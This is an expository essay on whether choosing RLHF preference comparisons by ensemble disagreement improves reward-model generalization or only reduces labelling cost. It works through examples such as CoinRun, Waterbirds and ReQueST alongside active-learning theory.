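# Do preference labels targeted at uncertain cases reduce reward misgeneralization, or only save labels?

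## How uncertain comparisons are chosen, and what would count as better generalization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People look at pairs of outputs and say which is better. Developers use these answers, called preference labels, to train a reward model, which scores any output. They then train the AI system itself, called the policy, to produce outputs that score well. Researchers first made the method work at scale on simulated robots and video games, and it has since become a standard stage in training large language models.

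Each preference label takes a person's attention. Active learning is the branch of machine learning that aims to reduce the number of labels needed, by choosing data points to label so that a model reaches a desired level of performance on as little labelled data as possible (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In RLHF it usually takes the form of targeting, in which developers train several reward models on the same labels, look for comparisons the models are uncertain about, and ask people to label those first.

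Targeting uncertain comparisons may only save labels, or it may also make the reward model more accurate in situations unlike its training data, so that a policy trained on it behaves better there too. A claim of "improved" reward learning can mean either, and the two require different measurements.

### From comparisons to scores

A single label records that a person preferred output A to output B. It does not record by how much, or why. To turn a pile of such choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and most of them take the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A is

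P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

which is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50%. If A leads by 1 point the probability is 73%, and if it leads by 2 points, 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the formula with the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

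The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

The reward model is a neural network fitted to the labelled comparisons. For text, developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with a part that outputs one number. For each comparison, the training program computes the probability that the network currently gives to the person's choice, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the network scores A 1 point above B. The penalty is then 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty. When the outputs are clips of behaviour, a clip's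 score is the sum of its steps' scores. Because raters sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any predicted preference at 95%.

### The targeting loop

A few thousand labels leave room for many different scoring functions that all fit them, and targeting makes use of that slack. Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, writes the loop out as an algorithm, which in outline runs:

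1. Run the policy and draw a candidate pool of unlabelled comparisons from what it produces.
2. Have every member of an ensemble (several reward models with the same task) predict which side of each comparison a person would prefer.
3. Compute an uncertainty score for each comparison from those predictions.
4. Ask people about the highest-scoring comparisons and add their answers to the labelled data.
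5. Retrain the ensemble on all the labels, train the policy on the resulting reward, and return to step 1.

Clarke used five networks and drew ten candidates for every label. Christiano and colleagues used three networks and the same ratio. The networks differ because each starts from its own random weights and trains on its own random sample of the labelled data.

Ensemble members have to agree where the existing labels settle a question, because they all fit the same data, but they can diverge elsewhere because they started from different weights. Their disagreement therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and can be removed with more labels. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or from real differences between people, and it persists however many labels one collects. Clarke gives the example of a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, which costs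 as much to label as any other but barely improves the model.

Ensembles of full-size networks require a lot of compute. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reduces this by keeping one pretrained language model frozen and training only a set of small output heads on top of it. The mean of the heads' outputs is the reward, and their standard deviation is the epistemic uncertainty. However, the heads can share errors that come from the frozen model. For example, if that model represents two answers identically, every head must score them identically, so disagreement among the heads can't reveal a difference that people would have seen.

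### Two scores, with numbers

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) compare the two most natural scores for an ensemble. One of them, vote variance, is p(1−p), where p is the fraction of members that predict A will be preferred to B. With five members, a 3–2 split gives the maximum score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, a 4–1 split gives 0.16, and a unanimous vote gives 0.

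Information gain uses the members' probabilities as well as their votes. It is based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. For a probability q, entropy is H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q), which is 1 bit at 50–50 and 0 bits at certainty. The score is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. If one member gives A a 0.9 chance and another gives it 0.1, their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the uncertainty a label is expected to resolve. If both members give 0.5, the average prediction and each member's own prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the information gain is 0.

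The two scores can rank the same comparisons quite differently, as a few calculated cases with five members show.

| Each member's probability that A wins | Vote variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.0003 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.55, 0.55 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Vote variance can be as high when the ensemble members' predictions fall just on either side of 50% as when they differ sharply. It is also zero when all members predict that A is preferred, even if their probabilities differ. Still, in experiments by Shin and colleagues, which drew candidate comparisons from stored recordings of behaviour, ensemble disagreement outperformed the alternatives they tried.

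Some researchers have used a third quantity, the ensemble members' average entropy alone, but Kaufmann and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. Average entropy measures the randomness that the model expects in people's answers, so selecting for it gives annotators the pairs that are closest in quality and hardest to judge. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) instead uses average entropy to exclude pairs. Its system, a current version of the loop for language models, samples 20 responses to each prompt and has every ensemble member vote for the best one. Prompts on which the votes scatter widely go to the labeller, and the ensemble labels the rest. Before choosing a pair of responses, the system discards any pair whose average entropy exceeds 0.6 (in natural-logarithm units, where the maximum is 0.69), because such pairs are considered inherently ambiguous.

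That reasoning can fail because ensemble members can all predict near 0.5 either when people are divided or when no member has yet learned the feature on which people decide. Information gain is near zero in both cases, although a label would be valuable only in the second. The definitions separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty cleanly, but an ensemble can only estimate the split from what its members have already learned.

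### What happened when random choice replaced disagreement

Christiano and colleagues introduced targeting to deep RLHF and were the first to test whether it helped. They used simulated robots and Atari games, and annotators compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds to answer. On all the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 labels nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. The team selected the pairs of clips on which their three networks' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and said they would rather have ranked queries by the expected value of the information.

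They then ran ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to measure its effect. In one, they picked comparisons uniformly at random and changed nothing else. A program that knew the true reward supplied 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and they averaged results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games. They concluded that choosing by disagreement "actually impairs performance" in some tasks. Clarke reads the same results as showing that it did better than random choice on some tasks, no differently on others, and worse on a few. A 2018 follow-up by Borja Ibarz and others, which added human demonstrations to the method, chose comparisons at random instead.

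In his dissertation, Clarke tried to explain that result by testing four uncertainty scores, larger ensembles and full retraining between rounds. He concluded that the benefit depends on two properties of the task: how many labels a good reward model needs, and how often the policy produces informative clips. When a handful of random comparisons are enough to train a good reward model, selecting them by uncertainty can save few labels.

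Another ablation in the 2017 paper bears more directly on generalization. It used only labels collected at the start of training. As the policy improved, it reached situations that those labels did not cover, and there the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the tennis-like game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. Labelling the policy's latest behaviour guards against this, but a developer can choose those comparisons at random, as the random-choice ablation did. The experiments therefore show a failure of generalization when labels come only from early behaviour, but no comparable failure when fresh comparisons are chosen without regard to disagreement.

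Experiments with language models have not settled whether choosing uncertain comparisons works better than choosing at random. Singhal and colleagues ran a control that sent prompts to the labeller at random, in the same proportion as their system did. Across three runs on a model with one billion parameters, choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate against the untrained model at every label budget the two methods shared. Their labeller was a reward model with perfectly consistent answers, so the test leaves out the noise of human judgement. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) also compares active selection with random choice at matched budgets, using a method that filters first by the policy's uncertainty and then by the reward margin. As its title suggests, it finds little advantage over random choice. It raises the possibility that when a strong pretrained model generates the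 candidates, the pool is already so rich that any sample from it will do.

### Reward misgeneralization

A reward model misgeneralizes when it fits its training comparisons but rewards the wrong thing in new situations. For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the gap as the mismatch between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the training distribution and on the optimized policy's outputs. The usual example is length. If people in the training data mostly preferred the longer answer, a reward model can predict their preferences well by scoring length, and it will keep rewarding length when the policy starts to pad its answers.

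CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), provides a clear example of misgeneralization. The character starts at the far left of the level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels, then tested them on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged obstacles skillfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

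The training levels gave the agents no evidence that this was wrong. In the notation of *CoinRun* (2023), R = R′ on every training level, where R is the reward "get the coin" and R′ is the reward "go to the right". Adding more levels of the same sort does not help, because the two rewards agree on those too. Varying the coin's position does help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour at test time. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to seek the coin wherever it was.

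In these experiments the game supplied a correct reward throughout, but the policy learned the wrong goal. Much the same problem arises with a learned reward. Suppose people compare clips from levels with the coin at the right-hand end. They prefer the clips in which the character gets the coin, which are also the clips in which it reaches the right-hand end. A reward model that scores getting the coin and one that scores reaching the right-hand end fit those labels equally well. Telling them apart requires a distinguishing case, which is a comparison where two rewards that both fit the existing labels rank the two clips differently. For example, in one clip the character could take a coin from the middle of the level and stop, while in the other it runs past that coin to the right-hand end.

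Targeting would bring such a comparison to a person's attention only if the candidate pool contains it and the ensemble includes networks of both kinds. The pool will not contain it if every level has its coin at the end. If all five networks have learned "right-hand end" because it is easier to learn, their predictions for the distinguishing case will agree, and the loop will not select it. The 2% figure shows how much effect a few distinguishing cases can have once they are in the training data, but in that experiment the researchers added them by hand.

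### Telling a saving from a change

The two claims for targeting predict different curves of accuracy against number of labels. Accuracy here is the share of comparisons on which the reward model ranks the two outputs as people do. We can measure it in distribution, on new comparisons like those in the original pool, and out of distribution, on comparisons unlike them. Both accuracies rise with more labels.

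If targeting only saves labels, its accuracy curves are the same as those for random choice, but shifted towards fewer labels. Suppose, using invented figures, that random choice reaches 75% accuracy in distribution and 60% out of distribution after 10,000 labels, and targeting reaches the same accuracies after 2,000. The developer has used 80% fewer labels, but the reward model is no better in unfamiliar situations than the one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Suppose instead that targeting reaches 75% in distribution and 68% out of distribution after 2,000 labels. The two reward models are then equally accurate on familiar comparisons, but the targeted one is more accurate on unfamiliar ones. A shift towards fewer labels can't produce that difference, so the targeted labels have changed what the model learned.

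The informative comparison is out-of-distribution accuracy at equal in-distribution accuracy. Comparing at equal numbers of labels, which is more common, mixes label savings with better generalization. With 2,000 labels, random choice might reach 68% in-distribution and 55% out-of-distribution (again invented). Targeting's 75% and 60% then looks like a five-point improvement in generalization, even though random choice would reach the same accuracies with five times as many labels. More generally, let a(n) and b(n) be the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies after n random labels. Under the efficiency claim, targeting with n labels gives a(kn) and b(kn), where k is the saving factor (5 in the example). If b is plotted against a, the curves for targeting and random choice then coincide, whatever the value of k. If targeting improves generalization, its curve lies above the one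 for random choice.

Both reward models must be tested on the same in-distribution set, drawn at random from the original pool rather than from the labels selected for either model. The comparison also needs several training runs, because models with the same score on familiar cases can differ widely elsewhere by chance, as in CoinRun. Scoring the reward model directly is better than judging it only through the policy, because on some benchmarks a good policy is no evidence of a good reward. When Shin and colleagues replaced the true reward with zeros or a constant in a set of standard benchmarks for learning from stored data, the policies on many of them did about as well as before, or better.

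A targeted model can pass this test even if random labels would eventually produce the same generalization. Suppose that one comparison in a thousand in the pool is a distinguishing case. Ten thousand random labels would include about ten of them, while a targeted sample might include hundreds. These cases are too rare to affect in-distribution accuracy much, so the targeted model would have higher out-of-distribution accuracy at equal in-distribution accuracy, and would pass. Random choice would also gather hundreds of these cases, given enough labels. "Changed generalization" here therefore means only that random labels would not have produced the same result by the time the two models performed equally well on ordinary comparisons, which is when a developer is likely to stop labelling.

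Much of the research on targeting aims to save labels, so it does not set out to run this test. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) states its objective as minimizing the number of queries to human labellers while maintaining the quality of the reward model. Singhal and colleagues plot win rate against the number of labels. Such a plot can show that targeting saves labels, but a reward model that generalizes differently could produce the same line as one that only learned faster.

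There are four views of what targeting achieves. The first is that disagreement between reward models identifies comparisons that distinguish between possible reward functions, so targeted labels change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. The second is that targeting only saves labels, and the model handles new situations no better than it eventually would have with random labels. Critics of ensembles argue that the errors most worth correcting are the ones every member makes, or makes confidently, so targeting misses them. Others defend targeting because it reserves scarce human judgement for comparisons on which the models disagree and leaves the rest to cheaper labels.

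## The case that targeted labels change what the reward model learns

People who expect targeting to improve generalization point out that several rewards can fit the same labels but differ on new cases. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes this formally. Misgeneralization can occur when two settings of a network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, both perform well on the training data but give different outputs on the test data. Which setting training reaches depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to learn some patterns before others) and on chance, such as the random starting weights. A label on a case where the two settings disagree is evidence against one of them. Researchers can look for such cases where an ensemble of models disagrees, without knowing beforehand what the cases look like. In this identification argument, the purpose of labelling is to work out which reward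 is right, rather than to practise predicting preferences.

In an example from the same paper's appendix, an assistant learns Alice's flight preferences as a weighted sum of price, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In both training examples, she picks a nonstop night flight over flights with a stop. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 fit her choices just as well, and an assistant that learns those will book her expensive night flights.

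The assistant now offers Alice two nonstop flights, a day flight priced at 4 and a night flight priced at 7. Her true weights score them −4 and −10, so she chooses the day flight. The wrong weights score them 4 and 9. Her choice rules out those weights, along with every other set for which three times the price weight plus the night weight is above zero. The weights 1, −5 and −3.5 still fit all of her answers and favour more expensive flights, so the assistant would need to ask another question, about two nonstop day flights at different prices. Each well-chosen label rules out some of the remaining rewards, whereas another choice between a nonstop flight and one with a stop might rule out none.

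### How quickly a distinguishing case turns up

In CoinRun the rival rewards are "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". Suppose again that 1 comparison in 1,000 distinguishes them. Then 1,000 random labels have a 63% chance of including at least one such comparison (1 − 0.999^1,000), and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 labels. If the ensemble contains networks that have learned each reward, they will agree on nearly all the other comparisons but disagree on the distinguishing one, so the loop can send it to a person straight away.

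The ensemble still has to score about 1,000 candidates to find one distinguishing case, so the size of the pool limits the gain. Christiano and colleagues used ten candidates for every label, as did Clarke. At that ratio, targeting can raise the share of distinguishing cases among the labels at most tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

A label is stronger evidence when people answer more reliably. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, someone who cares about the coin picks the coin clip 95% of the time, and someone who cares about the right-hand end picks it 5% of the time. One label in favour of the coin then multiplies the odds on the coin reward by 19, and two multiply them by 361.

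That arithmetic applies to a choice between two fixed rewards. A network that retrains on a thousand labels can fit one odd label as an exception and keep the wrong rule for everything else. Monster Gridworld, another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows that informative training data may not be enough. The agent gains reward for apples, loses it when monsters hit it, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. The training data was enough to tell the two goals apart, because apples earned reward and shields never did, but an agent with the wrong goal still performed well enough. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved correctly. Cases that distinguish the right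 goal from the wrong one have to be common enough in the labels to affect training, which is a reason to want a method that collects more of them.

The argument also covers only the reward model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want, from goal misgeneralization, in which the system learns a goal that proves wrong in use. It notes that both can happen together. In RLHF, a reward model that has misgeneralized gives the policy a misspecified objective. Targeted labels might repair that objective, but a policy can still learn the wrong goal from a correct objective, as the original CoinRun agents did.

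### Two conditions

Targeting works in this way only if the candidate pool contains a distinguishing case and the ensemble includes both rewards. The table shows the four combinations for 1,000 labels. It assumes a large pool, in which distinguishing cases are either absent or 1 in 1,000, and ensemble members that are sure of their predictions.

| Distinguishing cases in the pool | Ensemble holds both rewards | Chance that targeting labels one | Chance that random choice labels one | When the coin is elsewhere in deployment |
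|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nearly 100% | 63% | Labels have probably settled the matter |
| Yes | No | Near 0 | 63% | With targeting, members agree on the wrong reward |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 | Members disagree |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | Members agree on the wrong reward |

If the pool has no distinguishing case, the method of choosing labels makes no difference. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) write in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* that "a model cannot elicit labels for examples that do not exist". Such gaps can be hard to foresee. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" would agree throughout her records, and nobody would have thought to add a pandemic.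 An ensemble with both goals represented among its members would still be useful, because the members would start to disagree once the pandemic began, which could serve as a warning.

Targeting does worse than random choice when the pool contains distinguishing cases but every network in the ensemble has learned to reward reaching the right-hand end. If all five networks give the clip in which the agent runs past the coin a 95% chance of winning, vote variance and information gain are both zero, and the comparison ranks last. Comparisons between two clips in which the agent gets about equally far to the right rank higher, because the networks' predictions differ slightly. The labels then refine the wrong reward.

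Random choice doesn't depend on what the networks predict, so its chance of finding a distinguishing case stays at 63%. If it finds one, the label has a large effect on training, because a network that gave the person's choice a 5% chance incurs a penalty of 3.0, compared with 0.05 for a network that gave it 95%. A developer who is unsure whether the ensemble contains both rewards could choose half of the labels at random, which would make the chance of finding a distinguishing case at least 39%.

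How often ensembles satisfy the condition is an empirical question, because random starting weights alone may not give the members enough variety.

### Unsure classifiers and mismatched backgrounds

Tamkin and colleagues tested the identification argument on classifiers, which label single images or texts instead of comparing pairs. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds edited onto land or water backgrounds. In the training pool the background matches the bird 95% of the time, so a classifier can score well by learning to recognize either the bird or the background. In the validation set the background matches only half the time. They started with BiT, an image model pretrained on a large collection of pictures, and trained it further on 40 labelled photographs. They then added 320 labels, five at a time, choosing the photographs on which the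 model was least confident, which is a measure of one model's uncertainty rather than of disagreement within an ensemble.

With the same number of labels, choosing examples by uncertainty gave validation accuracy 11 percentage points higher than choosing at random, and it needed only a fifth of the labels to match the final accuracy of random selection. Most of the gain came from photographs in which bird and background did not match, where accuracy rose by 25 points on average. These figures allow a rough version of the comparison at equal in-distribution accuracy. If the overall average weights the four combinations of bird and background equally, accuracy on matched photographs must have fallen by about 3 points. On data like the training pool, where 95% of photographs match, the model would have been a point or two worse. Uncertainty-based selection looks like it changed what the classifier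 learned, because a classifier that had only learned faster would have improved on both kinds of photograph.

The team's other checks support that reading. The model selected mismatched photographs far more often than random choice did, and it was not simply selecting the rarer type of bird. When the team built versions of the dataset with more mismatched photographs, the advantage over random choice shrank, which is expected if the benefit comes from finding rare distinguishing cases.

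The gains on other data were smaller: 9 points on photographs from wildlife cameras, 2 points on spotting people in scenes with trees or buildings, and 1 point on Amazon reviews by new reviewers. On tumour images and satellite photographs, which look very different from BiT's pretraining data, choosing by uncertainty did about the same as random choice or worse.

Without pretraining, the method gave no benefit or a negative one. A network of the same design that hadn't been pretrained mostly selected photographs with water backgrounds, whichever bird they showed. This resembles the ensemble that lacks one of the rewards, since a network that doesn't represent the bird separately from its background can't be uncertain about the right photographs. To test this explanation, the team trained linear classifiers on the networks' internal features to distinguish the four combinations of bird and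 background. After both networks had trained on the first 40 photographs, the classifiers reached about 42% accuracy with the pretrained network and 32% with the other, compared with 25% for guessing. That difference is modest for explaining such a large effect on labelling.

Other work on pretrained image models is mixed. *Plex* (2022) reports that choosing examples by uncertainty took roughly 20 to 30% fewer labels than choosing at random to reach the same accuracy, but this comparison doesn't test generalization. In *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021), an older selection method chose worse images when given a pretrained network, at most labelling budgets on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. However, that experiment trained the final classifier from scratch, so pretraining could help only in choosing the images.

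### Training the members to disagree

Another way to meet the second condition is to build an ensemble that represents rival explanations. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output heads. Each head must fit the labelled data, and the heads must make nearly independent predictions on unlabelled data from the new situation.

Independence matters more than disagreement here. A head that always predicted the opposite of another would disagree with it on everything while relying on the same feature. The training penalty is therefore the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

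I = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where a and b are the two heads' predictions and the sum runs over all combinations of answers. For two heads that each answer yes half the time, the penalty is 1 bit if they always agree and also 1 bit if they always differ. It falls to 0 only when knowing one answer is no help in guessing the other, which makes them differ on half of the cases. After training, the researchers label the cases on which the heads' predictions are furthest apart and keep the head that gets the most right.

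They tested this on a harder version of Waterbirds, from which they had removed every mismatched training photograph. The background therefore predicted the label perfectly during training, much as the right-hand end does in CoinRun. They report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classifies worst.

| Method, with two heads or two models | Worst-group accuracy |
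|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen with targeted labels | 36.0% |
| Heads trained to disagree, best head chosen with targeted labels | 82.4% |

This is close to a direct test of the condition that the ensemble must hold both explanations. Targeted labels did almost nothing for an ordinary ensemble, because neither member had learned to rely on the bird. When the heads were trained to disagree, four labels from the new situation gave better results than two rival retraining methods did with 128. On an artificial task where each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, one targeted label was enough to identify the better head.

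Training for disagreement doesn't guarantee that the model will find the right feature. In a test with four image features that all predicted the label, a network with four heads identified the easiest, a handwritten digit, with 99.4% accuracy. Its best head for the hardest feature, a small photograph, reached 53.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A model trained for that feature alone reached 68.7%, so the best head missed some of what could be learned about it.

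Lee and colleagues also make a concession that bears on targeting itself. As long as the procedure selects the best head, they write, the way of choosing cases for labelling "only affects label efficiency". The final model is the same whether the labels were targeted or random. They give a bound on the number of random labels that will find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

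Here Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads whose error rates differ by 50 percentage points, about 35 random labels are enough for 95% confidence. So in this experiment the change in generalization comes from the diverse heads, and targeting reduces the number of labels needed to choose between them. This point matters less when the cases that distinguish the heads are rare in the pool, because a limited number of random labels may not be enough to identify the better head.

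### Generating the missing comparison

Ordinary behaviour in the training environment may never produce a case that distinguishes one set of values from another. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by generating queries instead of drawing them from a pool. The paper illustrates the idea with the trolley problem. A consequentialist, who wants the fewest people harmed, and a deontologist, who would not divert a train towards anyone, agree whenever one of the tracks is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. If all the training cases are like that, no number of labels will show which values a person holds. The two disagree when the current track has more people on it but the other track is not empty, and a system that generates its own queries can create that case.

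The ReQueST system learns a model of how the environment behaves, then searches for simulated behaviour that would be useful to label. One type of query maximizes disagreement among four reward networks. Other types select behaviour with a high predicted reward, a low predicted reward, or little resemblance to anything labelled so far. A setting controls how far queries can stray from realistic behaviour. A program with access to the true reward labelled individual steps as good, unsafe or neutral.

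In one task, an agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. During training it starts at the lower left and rarely comes near the trap, but in the test it starts at the upper right, with the trap between it and the goal. Reward models trained on behaviour from the training environment detected none of the unsafe states, and agents that used them failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. In tests in the training environment, ReQueST did about as well as the alternatives or worse. A saving in labels would not easily explain an improvement that appears only in the new environment.

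However, that comparison changed both where the queries came from and how the system chose them. Reddy and colleagues separated the two by drawing random queries from the same learned model. In the square and in a handwritten-digit task, targeted queries mainly sped up learning. They led to clearly better performance only in the third task, a car-racing game. Most of the benefit in the square therefore seems to come from making queries about the trap possible, which is the condition on the pool. Each result comes from three training runs.

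ReQueST's queries for high predicted reward also exposed an error that queries chosen by disagreement might have missed. Early in training, the reward model predicted that continuing up and to the right past the goal was good behaviour. ReQueST generated a query there because the predicted reward was high, and the simulated user labelled it neutral. A developer who can't be sure that the ensemble includes both rewards has reason to use these queries as well as those chosen by disagreement.

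Generated cases also have to make sense to the person who labels them. A simulated user can label any state, but a human may not know how to judge a scene that could never occur. Freedom to generate unlikely positions was essential in the square, while the most realistic queries worked best in the racing game.

### Keeping several goals in play

An ensemble of several rewards doesn't have to be reduced to one before the policy is deployed. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests representing all the functions that fit the training data and deferring to humans wherever those functions disagree. This extends the same idea to deployment, where cases that distinguish the candidates but were missing from the pool may appear. The paper also cautions that representing every function that fits takes a great deal of computation, and that a system that acts only when all the candidates agree may be too cautious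 to be useful, since almost any action will score badly under at least one of them. Averaging over the candidates removes the need for them all to agree, but the outcome then depends heavily on their initial weights.

Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI alignment, favours having the system generate the competing goals itself. The ACE algorithm explores levels where the coin has moved, without reward information, and infers that "get the coin" and "go right" both fit the levels it trained on. It can then pursue both goals, or show a person one high-scoring picture for each and ask which is correct. Armstrong reports that pursuing both doubled the standard agent's advantage over a simple program that moves and jumps to the right, and that asking a person more than quadrupled it. One answer was enough because the algorithm had already narrowed the possibilities to two, using unlabelled levels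 where the two goals call for different behaviour.

An agent in CoinRun can pursue both goals by collecting a coin and heading right in the same level. In the trolley problem, no action satisfies both rewards, so the system needs an answer from a person before it acts.

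## The case that targeted labels only save annotation

Lee and colleagues conceded that the method of choosing cases affects only label efficiency, in a setting where they were choosing between a few ready-made output heads. The efficiency view of targeting applies the same reasoning to reward models in general. Suppose two developers use the same candidate pool, type of network and loss (the penalty that training minimizes), but one sends comparisons to people in random order and the other sends uncertain ones first. Once both have labelled the whole pool, they have identical data, so their reward models differ only because of randomness in training.

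Developers rarely label a whole pool, but a version of the argument holds for part of it. Write ℓ(x, r) for the average penalty that reward r incurs on comparison x, given how often people choose each side. As labels accumulate, training comes close to minimizing

L(r) = Σ w(x) ℓ(x, r)

where w(x) is the share of labels that go to comparison x. Random choice makes the shares roughly equal, while targeting gives more weight to uncertain comparisons. Now assume that one reward the network can represent, r*, predicts the right probability for every comparison. If people prefer A 80% of the time, a prediction of 0.8 costs 0.50 on average, while 0.7 costs 0.53 and 0.9 costs 0.54. The right probability is always the cheapest, so r* minimizes every term of the sum separately. It therefore minimizes the total under any weights, as long as the labels cover enough of the pool to rule out the other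 rewards.

Learning theorists call this assumption realizability. If no reward in the class is exactly right, the weights determine which errors remain after training, so the two developers can end up with different reward models.

The argument also holds only if both developers have the same pool, as they would with stored recordings or a fixed set of responses. In the loop Clarke wrote out, however, the policy produces the candidates. Different labels lead to different policies, so the two developers' pools diverge.

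The argument also doesn't show that the shared end point is a good one. If the pool contains no cases that distinguish the intended reward from a wrong one, both developers can end up with the same wrong reward. On the efficiency view, this misgeneralization comes from the pool and the network, so developers have to correct it by changing those.

### Finding a threshold by bisection

In the classical example, the learner has to find only one number. Suppose people accept answers up to some length t, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, reject anything longer, and never make mistakes. If the learner asks about 100 random lengths, the nearest labelled length on either side of t will be about 0.01 away on average. Locating t to within 0.01 therefore takes on the order of 100 random labels.

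A learner that chooses its own questions first asks about a length of 0.5. If people accept that length, t must be higher, and the learner asks about 0.75 next. If they reject it, the learner asks about 0.25. Each answer halves the interval that contains t, so seven answers leave an interval of 1/128, or about 0.008. Locating t to within about 0.001 takes about 1,000 labels with random labelling and ten with binary search. In general, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), an error of at most ε requires at least on the order of 1/ε labels with random labelling and on the order of log(1/ε) with binary search.

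Both learners end with the same rule, and *Activized Learning* (2011) makes this precise. The learner puts m unlabelled points in order, uses binary search to find where the answers change with log₂(m) + 1 labels, and fills in the remaining answers itself. It then trains on all m answers with the same method it would have used with random labels, and gets the same error rate because the training data are identical. For 1,024 points, people supply 11 labels instead of 1,024.

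An active learner can also choose examples to label at random, as a passive learner does. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) uses this to show that the best active method never needs more labels than the best passive one. The guarantee does not cover any particular scoring rule, so it is consistent with Christiano and colleagues' finding that choosing by disagreement hurt performance on some tasks.

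Pure bisection needs each answer before it can choose the next question, but developers usually send out labelling in batches. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) counts these batches, or rounds, separately from labels. Random labelling takes one round, and a fully adaptive learner takes one round per label. Intermediate schedules keep most of the saving in labels. For example, ten evenly spaced questions narrow t to an interval of length 1/11, and ten more inside that interval narrow it to 1/121. This takes 20 labels in two rounds, while bisection reaches about the same precision with seven labels in seven rounds.

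The threshold is an easy case because the answers change in only one place. Suppose instead that people object only to lengths within a band 0.01 wide, and the learner doesn't know where it is. Every answer is the same until a question lands inside the band, so the learner can't use bisection to find it. Hitting the band takes about 100 random questions on average, or about 50 evenly spaced ones. Bisection then quickly locates the band's edges.

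The 2014 analysis measures the difference with the star number. This is the largest number of points at which some rule in the class can have its answer changed at any one point, but not the others, to give another rule in the class. The star number is 2 for thresholds and unlimited for narrow bands, because a band could sit around any point. Active learning has a clear advantage when some rule in the class is exactly right and the star number is much smaller than d/ε, where d measures the complexity of the class.

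A rare case that distinguishes the two rewards is more like the band than the threshold, because the labels collected so far don't show where it is. Finding it without using labels to search requires an ensemble that already contains both rewards.

### Counting labels when people are inconsistent

People's preferences are noisy, so one label can't safely eliminate half of the possibilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses differ by 0.1 in true score, people choose the better one 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing that from a coin toss by two standard errors takes about 1,600 labels. The number of labels needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the difference in score.

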